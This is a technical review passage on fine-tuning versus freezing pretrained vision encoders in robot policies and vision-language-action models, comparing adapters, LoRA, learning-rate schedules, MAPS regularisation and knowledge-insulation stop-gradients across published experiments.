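*Adapting Pretrained ViTs with Convolution Injector for Visuo-Motor Control* (2024) later tested Sharma and colleagues' adapter in transformers on 12 simulated tasks, with mixed results. With VC-1, an encoder pretrained mostly on first-person video, the average score was 65.9 frozen, 78.8 with adapters and 80.7 after full fine-tuning. With CLIP, the corresponding scores were 45.5, 50.1 and 59.6, so adapters closed only a third of the gap between freezing and full fine-tuning. Tripling the bottleneck to 192 changed neither adapter score by more than 0.2 points, which suggests that the adapters weren't simply too small.

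The study's own module, CoIn, did much better than ordinary adapters with CLIP. It runs the raw image through a small convolutional network and lets the encoder's patch tokens draw on the output. This gives the encoder a second source of local detail, whereas an ordinary adapter can only modify the features that reach its layer. With CLIP's weights frozen and about 3.3 million trainable parameters, CoIn scored 67.9, above full fine-tuning without the module. With VC-1, which already suits robot tasks better, its lead over ordinary adapters was only 0.7 points. All these scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they are somewhat inflated.

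### The learning rate as a dial

A designer can also move gradually from freezing to full fine-tuning by scaling the encoder's learning rate. In its simplest form, each update to an encoder weight w is

w ← w − s · η · g

where g is the gradient, η is a base learning rate and s is the scaling factor. At s = 0 the encoder is frozen, and at s = 1 it trains at the full base rate. Encoders often train at a tenth of the head's rate, as in the experiments of Chi and colleagues and of Liang and colleagues. *CLASS* (2025), on a method for pretraining encoders from action sequences, gives preserving the pretrained representation as the reason for this ratio.

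A low learning rate slows changes to the encoder but does not by itself usefully limit their total size. The Adam family of optimisers, the usual choice, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, largely regardless of the gradient's size. Liang and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps with an encoder learning rate that peaked at 0.00001 and gradually fell almost to zero. Under that schedule, a weight pushed in the same direction throughout could move by about 0.5, far more than the size of a typical transformer weight. Real weights move much less because their updates change direction and partly cancel.

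Their measurements confirm that the features changed. Fine-tuning raised success in all ten pairings of encoder and benchmark, by 1 to 26 points. On RoboTwin, probes recovered the robot's actions more accurately from all five fine-tuned encoders, but recovered object positions less accurately from four of them. That loss is acceptable for a policy if its success rises, but it might worsen a reward based on the object's position.

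The same rate also produced very different gains for different encoders. VGGT-Ω, which was pretrained to reconstruct 3D geometry, rose from 50% to 76% on RoboTwin, while DINOv2 rose only from 49% to 52%. Either DINOv2 had less to gain or a tenth of the head's rate was wrong for it, and results from a single rate cannot show which.

The wrong training recipe can make fine-tuning worse than freezing. In *Adapting Pretrained ViTs with Convolution Injector for Visuo-Motor Control*, plain fine-tuning lowered VC-1's score from 65.9 to 55.1. Weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero, brought it to 58.9, and gradually lowering the learning rate during training brought it to 76.5. Finally, setting each layer's learning rate to 0.75 times that of the layer above brought it to 80.7. With this setting, the first of the twelve blocks learned at about 4% of the rate of the last. Testing only plain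 fine-tuning would have suggested that this encoder should stay frozen. In reinforcement learning, *VRL3* likewise describes the encoder's learning-rate scale as the only sensitive setting its method introduces.

### A sweep from frozen upward

*Latent RL Priors for Data-Efficient Dexterous Manipulation*, by Wang and colleagues, most directly tests how much to fine-tune the encoder. They first trained a simulated robot hand by reinforcement learning with access to exact object positions, then distilled 100,000 successful attempts into an action decoder, the network that outputs movements. They froze this decoder and trained a DINOv2 encoder and a connecting module to feed it camera information, using only an imitation loss.

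The sweep varied the factor on the encoder's learning rate from zero upward, with three random seeds per setting. The hand had to pick up a brush and bring it to a target position and orientation. The team measured error as the largest distance between four points on the brush and their targets. This error had to be within 1.5 cm under the strict criterion, or 5 cm under the relaxed one, on ten steps of the attempt.

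| Demonstrations | Effect of the encoder's learning rate under the strict criterion |
|---|---|
| 500 | Small updates beat freezing; larger ones lowered success and made it vary more between seeds |
| 1,000 | Small updates beat freezing; less sensitive to larger ones |
| 2,000 | Small updates beat freezing; less sensitive to larger ones |

Under the relaxed criterion, training the encoder helped less consistently. This fits the evidence that frozen features lack fine detail, since an encoder that locates the brush to within a few centimetres is accurate enough for the relaxed criterion but not for the stricter one. In a later experiment, the team trained the encoder at 0.2 times its base learning rate.

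The harm from large updates at 500 demonstrations looks like overfitting. The reported scores may understate it, because Wang and colleagues kept the best of each run's last five checkpoints, which favours runs whose success fluctuates. When they froze the encoder and swept the decoder's learning rate instead, no setting beat a frozen decoder. The decoder had learned from a large set of closely related movements, whereas DINOv2 had learned from general images, so it makes sense that only the encoder gained from further training. The sweep covers one simulated task and one encoder, and the best factor could easily differ elsewhere.

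### LoRA on the vision encoder

LoRA has matched full fine-tuning in many language tasks, but it did worse with vision encoders in two comparisons on real robots. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), a robot had to pick up a bottle, pour water into a mug and put the bottle on a coaster. The demonstrations came from 32 environments, each with its own objects, and the researchers tested the policies in conditions not seen in training. On a scale from 0 to 1, a large DINOv2 encoder scored 0.90 with full fine-tuning, 0.72 with LoRA at rank 8, and 0.00 when frozen. An encoder trained from scratch scored 0.03.

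With training data this varied, the encoder could still generalize to new places after full fine-tuning, and freezing it did not produce a usable policy. LoRA recovered most of the difference, but the paper reports only one rank, so the remaining gap of 0.18 could be due to too low a rank.

Ferchau, Pommer and Axenie (2026), in *On the Efficiency of LoRA Fine-Tuning for Vision-Language-Action Models*, varied the treatment of the vision encoder separately. They adapted π0, a vision-language-action model with 3.2 billion parameters, to an industrial arm that inserted bolts, sorted parts and pressed a bearing into its housing. Each of the four tasks had 200 demonstrations, and each policy attempted each task 20 times. The score is the average share of a task's steps that the robot completed.

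| Vision encoder | Rest of the model | Average progress | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully fine-tuned | Fully fine-tuned | 0.76 | 3,238 million |
| Fully fine-tuned | LoRA, rank 32 | 0.74 | 496 million |
| LoRA | LoRA, rank 32 | 0.43 | 91 million |
| Frozen | LoRA, rank 32 | 0.14 | 81 million |

The paper's main finding is that LoRA performs about as well as full fine-tuning while cutting the memory for weights and optimiser statistics from 36.2 to 10.8 gibibytes. But that result depends on fully training the vision encoder, which accounts for about 415 million of the 496 million trainable parameters. When LoRA replaced full training in the encoder as well, progress fell by 0.31, well outside the margins of error of about 0.08.

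This complicates the case for choosing LoRA when data is limited. *Visible Touch* (2026), for instance, adapts π0's successor with LoRA on the grounds that full fine-tuning overfits with up to 100 demonstrations per task. Full fine-tuning gave Ferchau and colleagues their highest score, though they had twice as many demonstrations per task and trained on all four tasks together.

Ferchau and colleagues attribute the drop to the encoder needing a more complex change than LoRA can express. They calculated the rank needed to reproduce 95% of the change that full fine-tuning made to each weight matrix, measured by its squared size. In the layers they examined, the average was 597 for the vision encoder, far above LoRA's 32. But it was 1,402 for the language model, where LoRA at rank 32 worked well, so a high-rank change can't be the whole explanation. The learning rate may also have contributed,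 because they used the same peak rate for every configuration and LoRA often needs a higher one than full fine-tuning. They varied the rank from 8 to 256 in the rest of the model but not in the vision encoder, where a higher rank and a higher learning rate would have been the obvious settings to try.

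## Conflicting results on freezing vision in vision-language-action models

Researchers disagree on whether freezing the vision encoder helps or hurts large policies such as π0, the model that Ferchau and colleagues adapted. *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that freezing cut success on four simulated tasks by 21 to 42 percentage points. Two months earlier, *MAPS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had found that freezing raised success on the same four tasks.

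### How a vision-language-action model is built

A vision-language-action model (VLA) usually starts as a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text from the internet to answer questions about pictures. Its vision encoder produces features for each patch of the image. A small network called the projector converts these features into the format the language model uses for words, and the language model then processes the image patches and the instruction as one sequence.

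Turning a vision-language model into a policy requires adding a way to produce actions. *OpenVLA* (2024), which introduced an open model with 7 billion parameters, reuses the language model's vocabulary. Each action consists of seven numbers. OpenVLA divides the usual range of each number into 256 equal steps and assigns the steps to the 256 least-used tokens, so the model predicts an action as it would predict seven words. Other VLAs add a separate network that outputs continuous values. In both designs, the action loss is computed after the language model, so its gradient has to pass back through billions of parameters to reach the vision encoder.

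One might expect a frozen encoder to do better in a VLA than in a small policy like CoRP, because a VLA has billions of trainable parameters after the encoder that can extract information from its features. Developers of vision-language models had also found that freezing the encoder usually gave better results when training on images and text.

### Experiments in which freezing lowered success

The OpenVLA paper reports that fine-tuning the vision encoder was crucial when training the model on 970,000 robot demonstrations. It then compares ways of adapting a slightly smaller version to a new robot arm. This version's only vision encoder was SigLIP, which is pretrained to match images with captions. The two tasks were putting a carrot in a bowl, with 50 demonstrations, and moving a named object onto a plate, with 150.

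| What *OpenVLA* trained | Success | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 69.7% | 7,188 million |
| Everything except the vision encoder | 47.0% | 6,760 million |
| Last layer and word embeddings | 30.3% | 465 million |
| Last layer, word embeddings and vision encoder | 62.1% | 914 million |
| LoRA on all parts, rank 32 | 68.2% | 98 million |

Each policy had 33 trials, a third of them with objects absent from the demonstrations. The standard errors are about 7 points, so the 22.7-point loss from freezing is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Training the vision encoder along with the last layer and word embeddings doubled the success rate compared with training only the last layer and word embeddings. LoRA on every part of the model, including the encoder, matched full fine-tuning, but it did not when Ferchau and colleagues applied it to π0.

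Newer vision-language models could have encoders better suited to robots. Zhang and colleagues turned a range of them into policies in the same way. They appended one trainable token to the input and passed the language model's output for that token to a small network that predicts the next few movements. The token and network made up less than 1% of the parameters. In three of the models, they also tested freezing the vision encoder or the word embeddings.

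They used two benchmarks, Calvin and SimplerEnv. In Calvin, a simulated arm receives five instructions in a row, and the score is the average number it completes. The policies trained in three scenes and were tested in a fourth with different colours. For SimplerEnv, the policies trained on BridgeData V2, a collection of real robot demonstrations, and were tested in a simulation of the same set-up.

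| Model | Calvin, vision trained | Calvin, vision frozen | SimplerEnv, vision trained | SimplerEnv, vision frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 3.86 | 2.86 | 48.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 4.06 | 2.82 | 46.8% | 25.5% |
| PaliGemma, 3 billion | 3.51 | 0.50 | 55.3% | 13.3% |

Freezing the word embeddings made almost no difference, changing the Calvin score by less than 0.2 and SimplerEnv success by at most 3 points.

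A large language model did not make up for the frozen encoder. The bigger Qwen model still had 7.6 billion trainable parameters when its encoder was frozen, yet it did much worse on both benchmarks than the smaller one with everything trained. PaliGemma with a frozen encoder scored lower on Calvin than the same network trained entirely from random weights, which reached 1.13. Raising the image resolution did not help either. When Zhang and colleagues went from 224 to 768 pixels a side, the drop in score from freezing the smaller Qwen model's encoder grew from 1.00 to 1.12 tasks.

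*Sensorimotor Alignment* repeats the comparison for that smaller Qwen model and adds a measurement of its features. The measurement is a score called S², which is high when scenes with similar features call for similar movements. Its calculation starts from several thousand recorded robot episodes:

1. Take one image and the instruction from each episode, and average the model's features for them into a single vector.
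2. For each episode, find the ten others with the most similar vectors.
3. Find the ten others in which the arm moved most similarly over the next few steps, allowing for differences in speed.
4. Measure how far the two lists overlap. If three episodes appear on both, the overlap is 0.3.

The reported S² is a weighted and normalised version of this overlap, computed over all episodes. Freezing the encoder lowered S² by 41% and success by 40%, but the similarity between these percentages means little because the two quantities are on unrelated scales. Across 12 finished VLAs, S² and success have a correlation of 0.72. The study also uses S² to rank encoders for computing visual rewards. However, the study compares only one frozen policy with one trained policy, so it can't establish that poor alignment caused the failures. Because it uses the recipe from *VLM4VLA*, it is a useful replication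 but adds no evidence about other kinds of VLA.

### An experiment in which freezing raised success

Huang and colleagues were concerned that training on actions makes a model forget what it learned from the internet. They froze different parts of two small VLAs whose vision encoders combine DINOv2 and SigLIP. Both started from a vision-language model with no robot training. They tested the first, MiniVLA-OFT, on SimplerEnv, using the same four tasks as Zhang and colleagues and shifted tests with unfamiliar surroundings and objects. They trained the second, VLA-Adapter, on the 90 tasks of LIBERO-90 and used four other LIBERO suites as its shifted tests.

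| Frozen part | SimplerEnv, familiar | SimplerEnv, shifted | LIBERO-90, familiar | LIBERO, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.5% | 8.9% | 83% | 2.5% |
| DINOv2 and SigLIP | 20.0% | 15.0% | 92% | 2.3% |
| DINOv2 only | 30.5% | 33.6% | 89% | 3.0% |
| SigLIP only | 31.0% | 29.7% | 73% | 1.0% |
| Language model | 0.0% | 1.2% | 29% | 1.5% |
| Vision and language | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19% | 0.3% |

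Freezing both vision encoders worked better than full fine-tuning in familiar scenes on both benchmarks. On SimplerEnv, the best policies in the table came from freezing only one encoder and letting the other adapt. The LIBERO-90 results are harder to interpret. Compared with full fine-tuning, freezing SigLIP alone lowered the score by 10 points, but freezing both encoders raised it by 9. Chance differences between training runs may explain part of this, since no repeated runs were reported. Policies rarely succeeded when the vision and language parts were both frozen, and Physical Intelligence, the company that developed π0, also found that a fully frozen backbone fails.

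Huang and colleagues concluded that freezing helps but is unreliable, because its effects vary from one benchmark to another. Their alternative, Module-Wise Proximity Scheduling or MAPS, trains every layer and pulls each one back toward its pretrained weights with a different strength. The layers are placed in order, with DINOv2 first, then SigLIP, the connecting layers and the language model. For layer k of K, the strength is

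λ_k = λ_max × (1 − (k − 1)/(K − 1))

It falls linearly from λ_max at the first layer to zero at the last. New parts, such as the action output, have no pretrained weights, so they train freely.

At each training step, the optimiser first makes its ordinary update, which gives provisional weights w′. MAPS can then correct them:

w = w′ − λ_k · r · (w′ − w₀)

Here w₀ is the pretrained weights, and r is the increase in the layer's distance from w₀ during this step, divided by its new distance from w₀. If the distance did not increase, r is zero. The correction also applies only when following the current gradient alone would move the layer back toward w₀. The optimiser can still move the layer away from w₀ in that case, because it averages over earlier gradients.

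If a step increases a layer's distance to its pretrained weights from 1.00 to 1.10, r is 0.10/1.10. With λ_k = 1, the correction returns the distance to 1.00. With λ_k = 0.5 it becomes 1.05, and with λ_k = 3 it becomes 0.80, which is closer to the pretrained weights than before the step. A small learning rate shortens every step but doesn't move a layer back toward its pretrained weights.

MAPS raised MiniVLA-OFT's success rate on SimplerEnv from 13.5% to 30.0% in familiar tests and from 8.9% to 35.8% in shifted ones. These results are about as good as those from freezing DINOv2 alone. On LIBERO, MAPS raised VLA-Adapter's success rate from 83% to 88% in familiar tests, but only from 2.5% to 4.75% in shifted ones.

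The gains were also large on a real arm, where MiniVLA-OFT learned four tasks from 600 demonstrations. Success rose from 40.0% to 72.5% in familiar conditions and from 22.5% to 52.5% with changed objects, with 40 trials for each figure. Huang and colleagues think the fully fine-tuned policy had overfitted to the small dataset. They did not test a frozen encoder on the real arm, so this result supports limiting fine-tuning but is not evidence for freezing the encoder.

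MAPS helped MiniVLA-VQ much less, though it has the same encoders and language model and differs only in its action output. On SimplerEnv, its success rate fell from 44.0% to 42.5% in familiar tests and rose from 32.9% to 34.4% in shifted ones. MiniVLA-VQ had performed far better than MiniVLA-OFT under full fine-tuning, so MAPS had less room to improve it.

### What action training does to pretrained features

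The argument for freezing assumes that action training damages what the model learned earlier. Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) looked for this damage in *Don't Blind Your VLA* by comparing OpenVLA with Prismatic, the vision-language model it was built from.

In one test, researchers showed the models photographs of cups, bottles and knives and asked whether the object was present. They then plotted the models' internal features for the object's name. Prismatic's features formed three separate groups, while OpenVLA's overlapped. In maps of attention to the image, a strong vision-language model's attention was concentrated on the object in question, while OpenVLA's spread into the background.

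Another test checked whether OpenVLA still recognised signs and symbols. The robot had to pick up a carrot, positioned to be easy to grasp, and place it on the board that showed a named item. Prismatic answered questions about the same scenes.

| What the boards showed | Prismatic, answering | OpenVLA, acting |
|---|---|---|
| Public information signs | 62% | 24% |
| Weather symbols | 62% | 32% |
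| Traffic signs | 48% | 29% |
| Arrows | 47% | 26% |
| Colours | 69% | 69% |

OpenVLA did as well as Prismatic on colours, which are useful in many robot tasks, but much worse on signs that rarely appear in robot data, which is the pattern forgetting would produce. However, the two models did different tasks, so some of the gap may come from errors in movement.

The features still differed clearly between images, although Kachaev and colleagues describe the overlapping groups as representation collapse. In another probe, they trained a simple classifier on fixed features to distinguish 100 kinds of ImageNet photograph. It was correct 79.9% of the time with features from the original OpenVLA and 77.5% after further fine-tuning on a simulated task. A classifier could not do this well if the features barely changed from image to image. Partial forgetting is therefore a better description of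 the damage. These policies learned by imitation, so the results are not evidence about reward drift.

To limit the damage, the researchers added a second term to the loss while fine-tuning OpenVLA on 1,400 simulated demonstrations:

total loss = action loss − 0.2 × average over patches of cos(P(h), t)

For each image patch, h is the feature vector in a middle layer of the language model, and t is the corresponding vector from the teacher, a separate frozen vision encoder called C-RADIOv3. P is a fixed network that converts h to the teacher's format, and the cosine is highest when the two vectors point in the same direction. Results were worse when P was trainable, probably because training could then reduce the loss by changing P while leaving the policy's features mostly unchanged. The teacher is only needed during training, so it doesn't slow the finished policy.

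They tested the policies under 13 kinds of change. Averaging their results within each group gives:

| What changed in the test | Ordinary fine-tuning | With alignment | Vision frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and instructions | 53% | 61% | 3% |
| Textures, backgrounds and image noise | 66% | 72% | 2% |
| Positions of objects and arm | 33% | 39% | 3% |

Alignment raised success in 12 of the 13 tests, by 6 to 7 points on average, while freezing the vision encoder made the policy almost useless. The results also compare frozen and fine-tuned encoders under unfamiliar textures, a comparison that was missing for small policies, and show that freezing did not protect this VLA against the change in textures.

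The choice of teacher greatly affected the result. The alternatives included SigLIP and DINOv2, the two encoders used to build OpenVLA's own vision encoder. Aligning to SigLIP gave 54%, 65% and 35% in the three groups, almost the same as ordinary fine-tuning, while DINOv2 gave roughly half of C-RADIOv3's gain. If the benefit came only from preserving the original features, these teachers should have worked better. The classifier was also more accurate with the aligned model (82.1%) than with OpenVLA before fine-tuning (79.9%). Alignment therefore seems to have added useful information from a stronger encoder as well as limiting the loss of the original features.

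Aligning the language model's middle layers gave 61% success on new objects and instructions, compared with 55% for aligning the vision encoder's output. Kachaev and colleagues infer that most of the degradation happens in those middle layers, where the model combines vision with language. Freezing the vision encoder does not prevent those layers from changing.

### Why the results disagree

On the four SimplerEnv tasks, policies with frozen vision did about equally badly in the two conflicting studies, scoring 13% to 28% in Zhang and colleagues' tests and 20% in Huang and colleagues'. The studies differ on full fine-tuning, which reached 47% to 56% in the models that Zhang and colleagues also tested frozen, but only 13.5% in MiniVLA-OFT. An explanation of the conflict therefore has to include why full fine-tuning did poorly in MiniVLA-OFT.

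An encoder that has already learned from robot actions might be safer to freeze. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-VL-4B to predict the actions in BridgeData V2, once with the encoder frozen and once with it trainable, before they built the policy from it.

| Training before the policy | SimplerEnv, vision then frozen | SimplerEnv, vision then trained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 56.3% |
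| Action prediction, vision frozen | 28.0% | 56.3% |
| Action prediction, vision trained | 45.7% | 59.4% |

Freezing the encoder lowered performance by 28.7 points, but by only 13.7 points when the encoder had first been trained on actions. Training only the language model at that stage had no effect, so the improvement came from changing the encoder. The images were real photographs, so the encoder was not just adapting to the look of a simulator. However, the final policy was trained on the same dataset, so the result may not hold for an encoder trained on other robots. The encoder also learned from robot images and actions together, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

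Earlier training on robot data does help a frozen encoder, but it can't explain the conflicting results. OpenVLA had already trained on robot data when freezing its vision encoder lowered its score by 23 points in one experiment and eliminated almost all its success in another. Freezing helped MiniVLA-OFT, which had no such training.

None of these studies varied the number of demonstrations for both a frozen and a trainable encoder. OpenVLA did not benefit from freezing with only 50 to 150 demonstrations per task, as it should have if scarce data favoured freezing. In Wang and colleagues' sweep of dataset sizes, which used a much smaller policy, updating the encoder slightly beat freezing it at every size. The MAPS result on a real robot arm is consistent with the idea that limiting updates to pretrained weights helps most when data is scarce, but it comes from a single dataset size.

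The difference between familiar and shifted tests doesn't explain why the studies disagree. Huang and colleagues tested the same policies under both conditions, which isolates this factor within their set-up. Freezing both encoders raised scores by 6.5 points in familiar SimplerEnv tests and 6.1 in shifted ones. On LIBERO, it raised scores by 9 points in familiar tests but not at all in shifted ones, where all the policies scored close to zero. Freezing also did badly on Calvin's unfamiliar scene and in all 13 tests by Kachaev and colleagues.

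**Choice of encoder.** Freezing the vision encoder lowered PaliGemma's SimplerEnv score by about twice as many points as it lowered either Qwen model's, even though all three followed the same recipe. Their language models also differ, so the encoder may not be responsible for the gap. Huang and colleagues isolated the effect of freezing DINOv2 or SigLIP within a single model, but the result changed with the benchmark. None of these experiments put different encoders into an otherwise identical VLA and compared each one frozen and trained.

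**Training length.** Zhang and colleagues trained for 50,000 steps on SimplerEnv with 512 examples per step, or 25.6 million in total. MiniVLA-OFT was trained for 100,000 steps with 64 examples per step, or 6.4 million in total. Full fine-tuning might have needed more training than MiniVLA-OFT received. But MiniVLA-VQ also trained on 6.4 million examples and reached 44%, so a short run doesn't necessarily produce a poor policy. No one has compared frozen and fine-tuned encoders at different training lengths.

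MiniVLA-VQ differed from MiniVLA-OFT in its action output and was trained with a learning rate one fifth as high. Either difference could explain why full fine-tuning worked so much better with MiniVLA-VQ. When Zhang and colleagues varied the learning rate tenfold on Calvin, it made little difference to fully trained models, but MiniVLA-OFT may have been more sensitive to it.

How the language model is trained may also affect how much freezing hurts. Two of the experiments with frozen vision trained the language model only through LoRA. In these, the VLA tested by Kachaev and colleagues had about 3% success, and π0, tested by Ferchau and colleagues, made 14% average progress. With frozen vision and a fully trained language model, OpenVLA reached 47%, but PaliGemma, which π0 is built on, reached only 13.3% on SimplerEnv. The experiments also used different tasks, so they are at most weak evidence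 that a frozen encoder requires larger changes elsewhere in the model.

The most useful next experiment would be to freeze the vision encoders in MiniVLA-VQ, which already works with full fine-tuning. If its success rate fell from 44% to around 20%, the benefit of freezing in MiniVLA-OFT would look like the result of a poorly trained baseline. Current evidence favors training a VLA's vision encoder with some restraint over freezing it.

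## Stopping the action loss from reaching the backbone

MAPS restrains fine-tuning by pulling every layer back toward its pretrained weights. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025), from Physical Intelligence, instead restricts which losses can change those weights. The method trains the whole backbone (the vision encoder and the language model together), but only by next-token prediction, the kind of loss language models already learn from. The loss on the robot's continuous movements does not update the backbone.

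The method responds to a weakness in π0. π0 has an action expert, a smaller network of 300 million parameters that uses the backbone's features to output continuous movements. The expert lets π0 make about 10 predictions per second, which is fast enough for real-time control, compared with 1.3 for π0-FAST, a version that outputs actions token by token. But the expert starts from random weights, and in π0 its loss also trains the backbone. Driess and colleagues argue that the early gradients from this loss damage the backbone's pretrained knowledge. In one of their examples, π0 was told to clear away a spoon and picked up a piece of rubbish instead.

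### Two losses and a stop-gradient

Under knowledge insulation, the backbone learns about actions from discrete tokens. A tokenizer called FAST takes the robot's next 50 movements, expresses each dimension as a sum of smooth waves, rounds the coefficients and compresses them into a short sequence of tokens. The backbone learns to predict these tokens the same way OpenVLA learns to predict its own action tokens. The backbone also trains on image-text examples, such as captions and questions about pictures.

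The expert learns the same movements a by flow matching, as CoRP does. For random noise ω and a mixture a_τ = τa + (1 − τ)ω, the combined loss is

loss = −Σ_j M_j · log p(token j+1 | tokens 1 to j) + α · M_act · ‖(ω − a) − f(a_τ)‖²

Here p is the probability the backbone assigns to the correct next token, and f is the expert's prediction of the direction between movement and noise. M_j selects the tokens the backbone must predict. M_act is zero for examples without actions, such as captioned photographs, so these examples train only the backbone.

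The two networks meet in the attention layers. These work like CoRP's resampler, but every token has its own query. It also has a key, which other tokens' queries are scored against, and a value, which goes into their weighted averages. With b for the backbone, e for the expert and sg for the stop-gradient, and leaving out the mask that controls which tokens can see each other, each layer computes

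backbone output = softmax(Q_b K_bᵀ) · V_b

(P_eb, P_ee) = softmax(Q_e · sg(K_b)ᵀ, Q_e · K_eᵀ)

expert output = P_eb · sg(V_b) + P_ee · V_e

The expert's loss could reach the backbone both through the keys, changing which backbone tokens the expert attends to, and through the values, changing what the expert gets from them. The stop-gradient therefore applies to both in every layer. Nothing from the expert appears in the first line, so the expert can't affect the backbone's features in the forward pass either. The mask also hides the FAST tokens from the expert, which could otherwise copy the answer from them during training. Because the flow loss now trains a separate set of weights, α can be 1.

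The stop-gradient blocks all gradient from the flow loss to the backbone, so the backbone has to learn about actions from another source. Driess and colleagues call this restriction sensible "if and only if" the backbone also learns to predict actions itself. Without FAST action tokens to predict, the backbone would learn only from image-text data, and without that data as well, it would be frozen.

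The backbone can therefore still forget even with insulation, because the token loss updates its weights. A reward computed from the backbone's features could also drift.

### How an untrained head distorts good features

The theoretical case against letting a new head train a good encoder comes from work on image classifiers. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analyse a model with two linear layers. The encoder is a matrix B, the head is a vector v, and the prediction for an input x is vᵀBx. Write r = y − vᵀBx for the error. The loss is r², and the chain rule gives

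∂loss/∂B = −2r · v xᵀ

A gradient step of size η therefore adds 2ηr · v xᵀ to B, which moves the features of the training input by

change in Bx = 2ηr‖x‖² · v

The features move along v, which is random at the start of training, and they move far because the untrained head makes large errors. This happens even if B starts out perfect.

If an input u is orthogonal to every training input x, then xᵀu = 0 and fine-tuning doesn't change its features. The head adapts to the features that did change, so its output for u is wrong. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

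To see the size of the effect, suppose the encoder computes one feature, z = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, the head multiplies z by v, and the correct output is x₁ + x₂. Pretraining has set b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the ideal head is v = 1. The head starts at v = −0.5, and the only training example is x = (1, 0), whose correct output is 1.

The model outputs −0.5, so r = 1.5. With a step size of 0.1, the first update correctly raises v to −0.2, but it also lowers b₁ to 0.85, even though b₁ was already right. Once v turns positive, b₁ grows again. With very small steps, training ends at v ≈ 0.83 and b₁ ≈ 1.20. Their product is 1, so the model now fits the training example. But b₂ is still 1, so for the input (0, 1) the model outputs 0.83 instead of 1. Starting the head at zero avoids the bad first step, but the head and encoder still grow together, and the model outputs 0.79 for that input.

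Kumar and colleagues prove a general version. If the pretrained features are perfect and the head starts random or at zero, fine-tuning has some error outside the range of the training data at every moment of training, so stopping early doesn't help. Their lower bound on that error increases with the head's initial misalignment,

φ² = |(v₀ᵀv*)² − (v*ᵀv*)²|

where v₀ is the starting head and v* the ideal one.

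This suggests training the head on the frozen encoder first, then fine-tuning everything. In the example, the first stage brings v to 1, which makes the error zero, so the encoder receives no gradient. The proof that this works covers only perfect features, for which freezing alone would do just as well. The experiments, which cover six image-classification datasets and ten test sets that differ from the training data, are more persuasive.

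| Training | Familiar images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning did beat the frozen encoder on the two test sets built to resemble the training data closely. It could also do so on test data that differed more from the training data when the pretrained encoder was weaker. This second exception matters for robots because it is often doubtful that their pretrained features are good. Frozen encoders in earlier sections frequently failed even in familiar scenes.

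### Results from Physical Intelligence

Driess and colleagues tested freezing the entire backbone and training only the expert, a harsher test than freezing only the vision encoder. The frozen model scored 0% at folding shirts and did badly at putting objects into a drawer. They argue that the backbone's features lack what control requires because its pretraining included no robot data.

Comparing the insulated model with joint training, which uses the same two losses but lets the flow loss reach the backbone, tests the effect of the stop-gradient itself. In the drawer task, set in a kitchen absent from the training data, the insulated model scored highest. π0 and joint training both had trouble following instructions, though the joint version there apparently had no image-text data. On a second task, clearing a table of 12 objects, joint training followed instructions well when its training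 included image-text data. Removing those data hurt it more than it hurt the insulated model. The stop-gradient and the image-text data thus seem to protect against much the same damage, so a designer who has one needs the other less. The stop-gradient still helped somewhat when the training data came from many kinds of robot, as joint training then completed less of the table task than the insulated model did.

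Another baseline supports the idea that the new weights cause the problem. It generates continuous actions with the backbone's own weights and adds only small input and output layers. It followed instructions better than π0, even though its action loss reached the backbone directly.

π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to reach similar performance on the table task. Little of that difference can be due to the stop-gradient. π0 has no token loss, and π0-FAST, which has a token loss and no expert, learned about as quickly as the insulated model. Training on both kinds of output costs about 20% more computation per step, a small price if it saves most of the steps.

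The method's lead is less clear on public benchmarks. On DROID's real-robot tasks, the insulated model scored 0.55, compared with 0.49 for π0 and 0.45 for π0-FAST, each with an error of 0.09, so the differences could be due to chance. On LIBERO's ten long tasks, the insulated model reached 85.8%, compared with 94.5% for OpenVLA-OFT, a modified OpenVLA that outputs continuous actions. The company's own tasks had only 10 attempts per policy. Driess and colleagues did not test the stop-gradient without action tokens, although their argument implies that it would fail in that case.

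### Tests by other groups

By November 2026, insulation was familiar enough that the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) listed it as a refinement that applies across many kinds of action output. That same month, *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* (Hancock, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported the missing experiment. It trained models with and without action tokens, and with the expert's loss either blocked from the backbone ("insulated") or allowed into it ("coupled"). All versions also learned from image-text data. Driving was scored by the share of a simulated route completed, and manipulation by average progress on three simulated tasks. The manipulation tests used a re-implementation of π0.5 and another VLA, MolmoAct2.

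| Model | Insulated, tokens | Coupled, tokens | Insulated, no tokens | Coupled, no tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 60.0% | 70.3% | 42.5% | 60.1% |
| π0.5, rebuilt | 19.5% | 30.7% | 10.3% | 32.9% |
| MolmoAct2 | 22.0% | 24.3% | 14.5% | 36.5% |

Insulation without action tokens did worst in every row, which confirms the condition Driess and colleagues set. But when both models had action tokens, the coupled model beat the insulated one in every row. In a separate test, the driving models only had to predict recorded trajectories. The insulated and coupled models performed almost equally well with action tokens, but without them, coupling cut the error by about a quarter.

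Insulation didn't visibly preserve language either. The driving models explain in words what they are about to do. With tokens, 64.7% of the insulated model's explanations matched the reference, compared with 64.9% of the coupled model's. This is a narrow test, since it covers only driving.

These results may understate what insulation can do. Each condition had only one training run, and the rebuilt π0.5 learned mostly from DROID's 350 hours of robot data, while the published π0.5 had more than 10,000 hours. The order of training also matters. When the driving backbone trained alone for 100,000 steps before the expert was added, the insulated and coupled models with tokens reached about the same result, 64.8% and 64.6%. The released MolmoAct2, whose backbone also learned action tokens before getting an insulated expert, reached 32.9% in the manipulation tests, well above the 22.0% in the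 table. An expert that cannot change the backbone probably does better when the backbone already represents actions.

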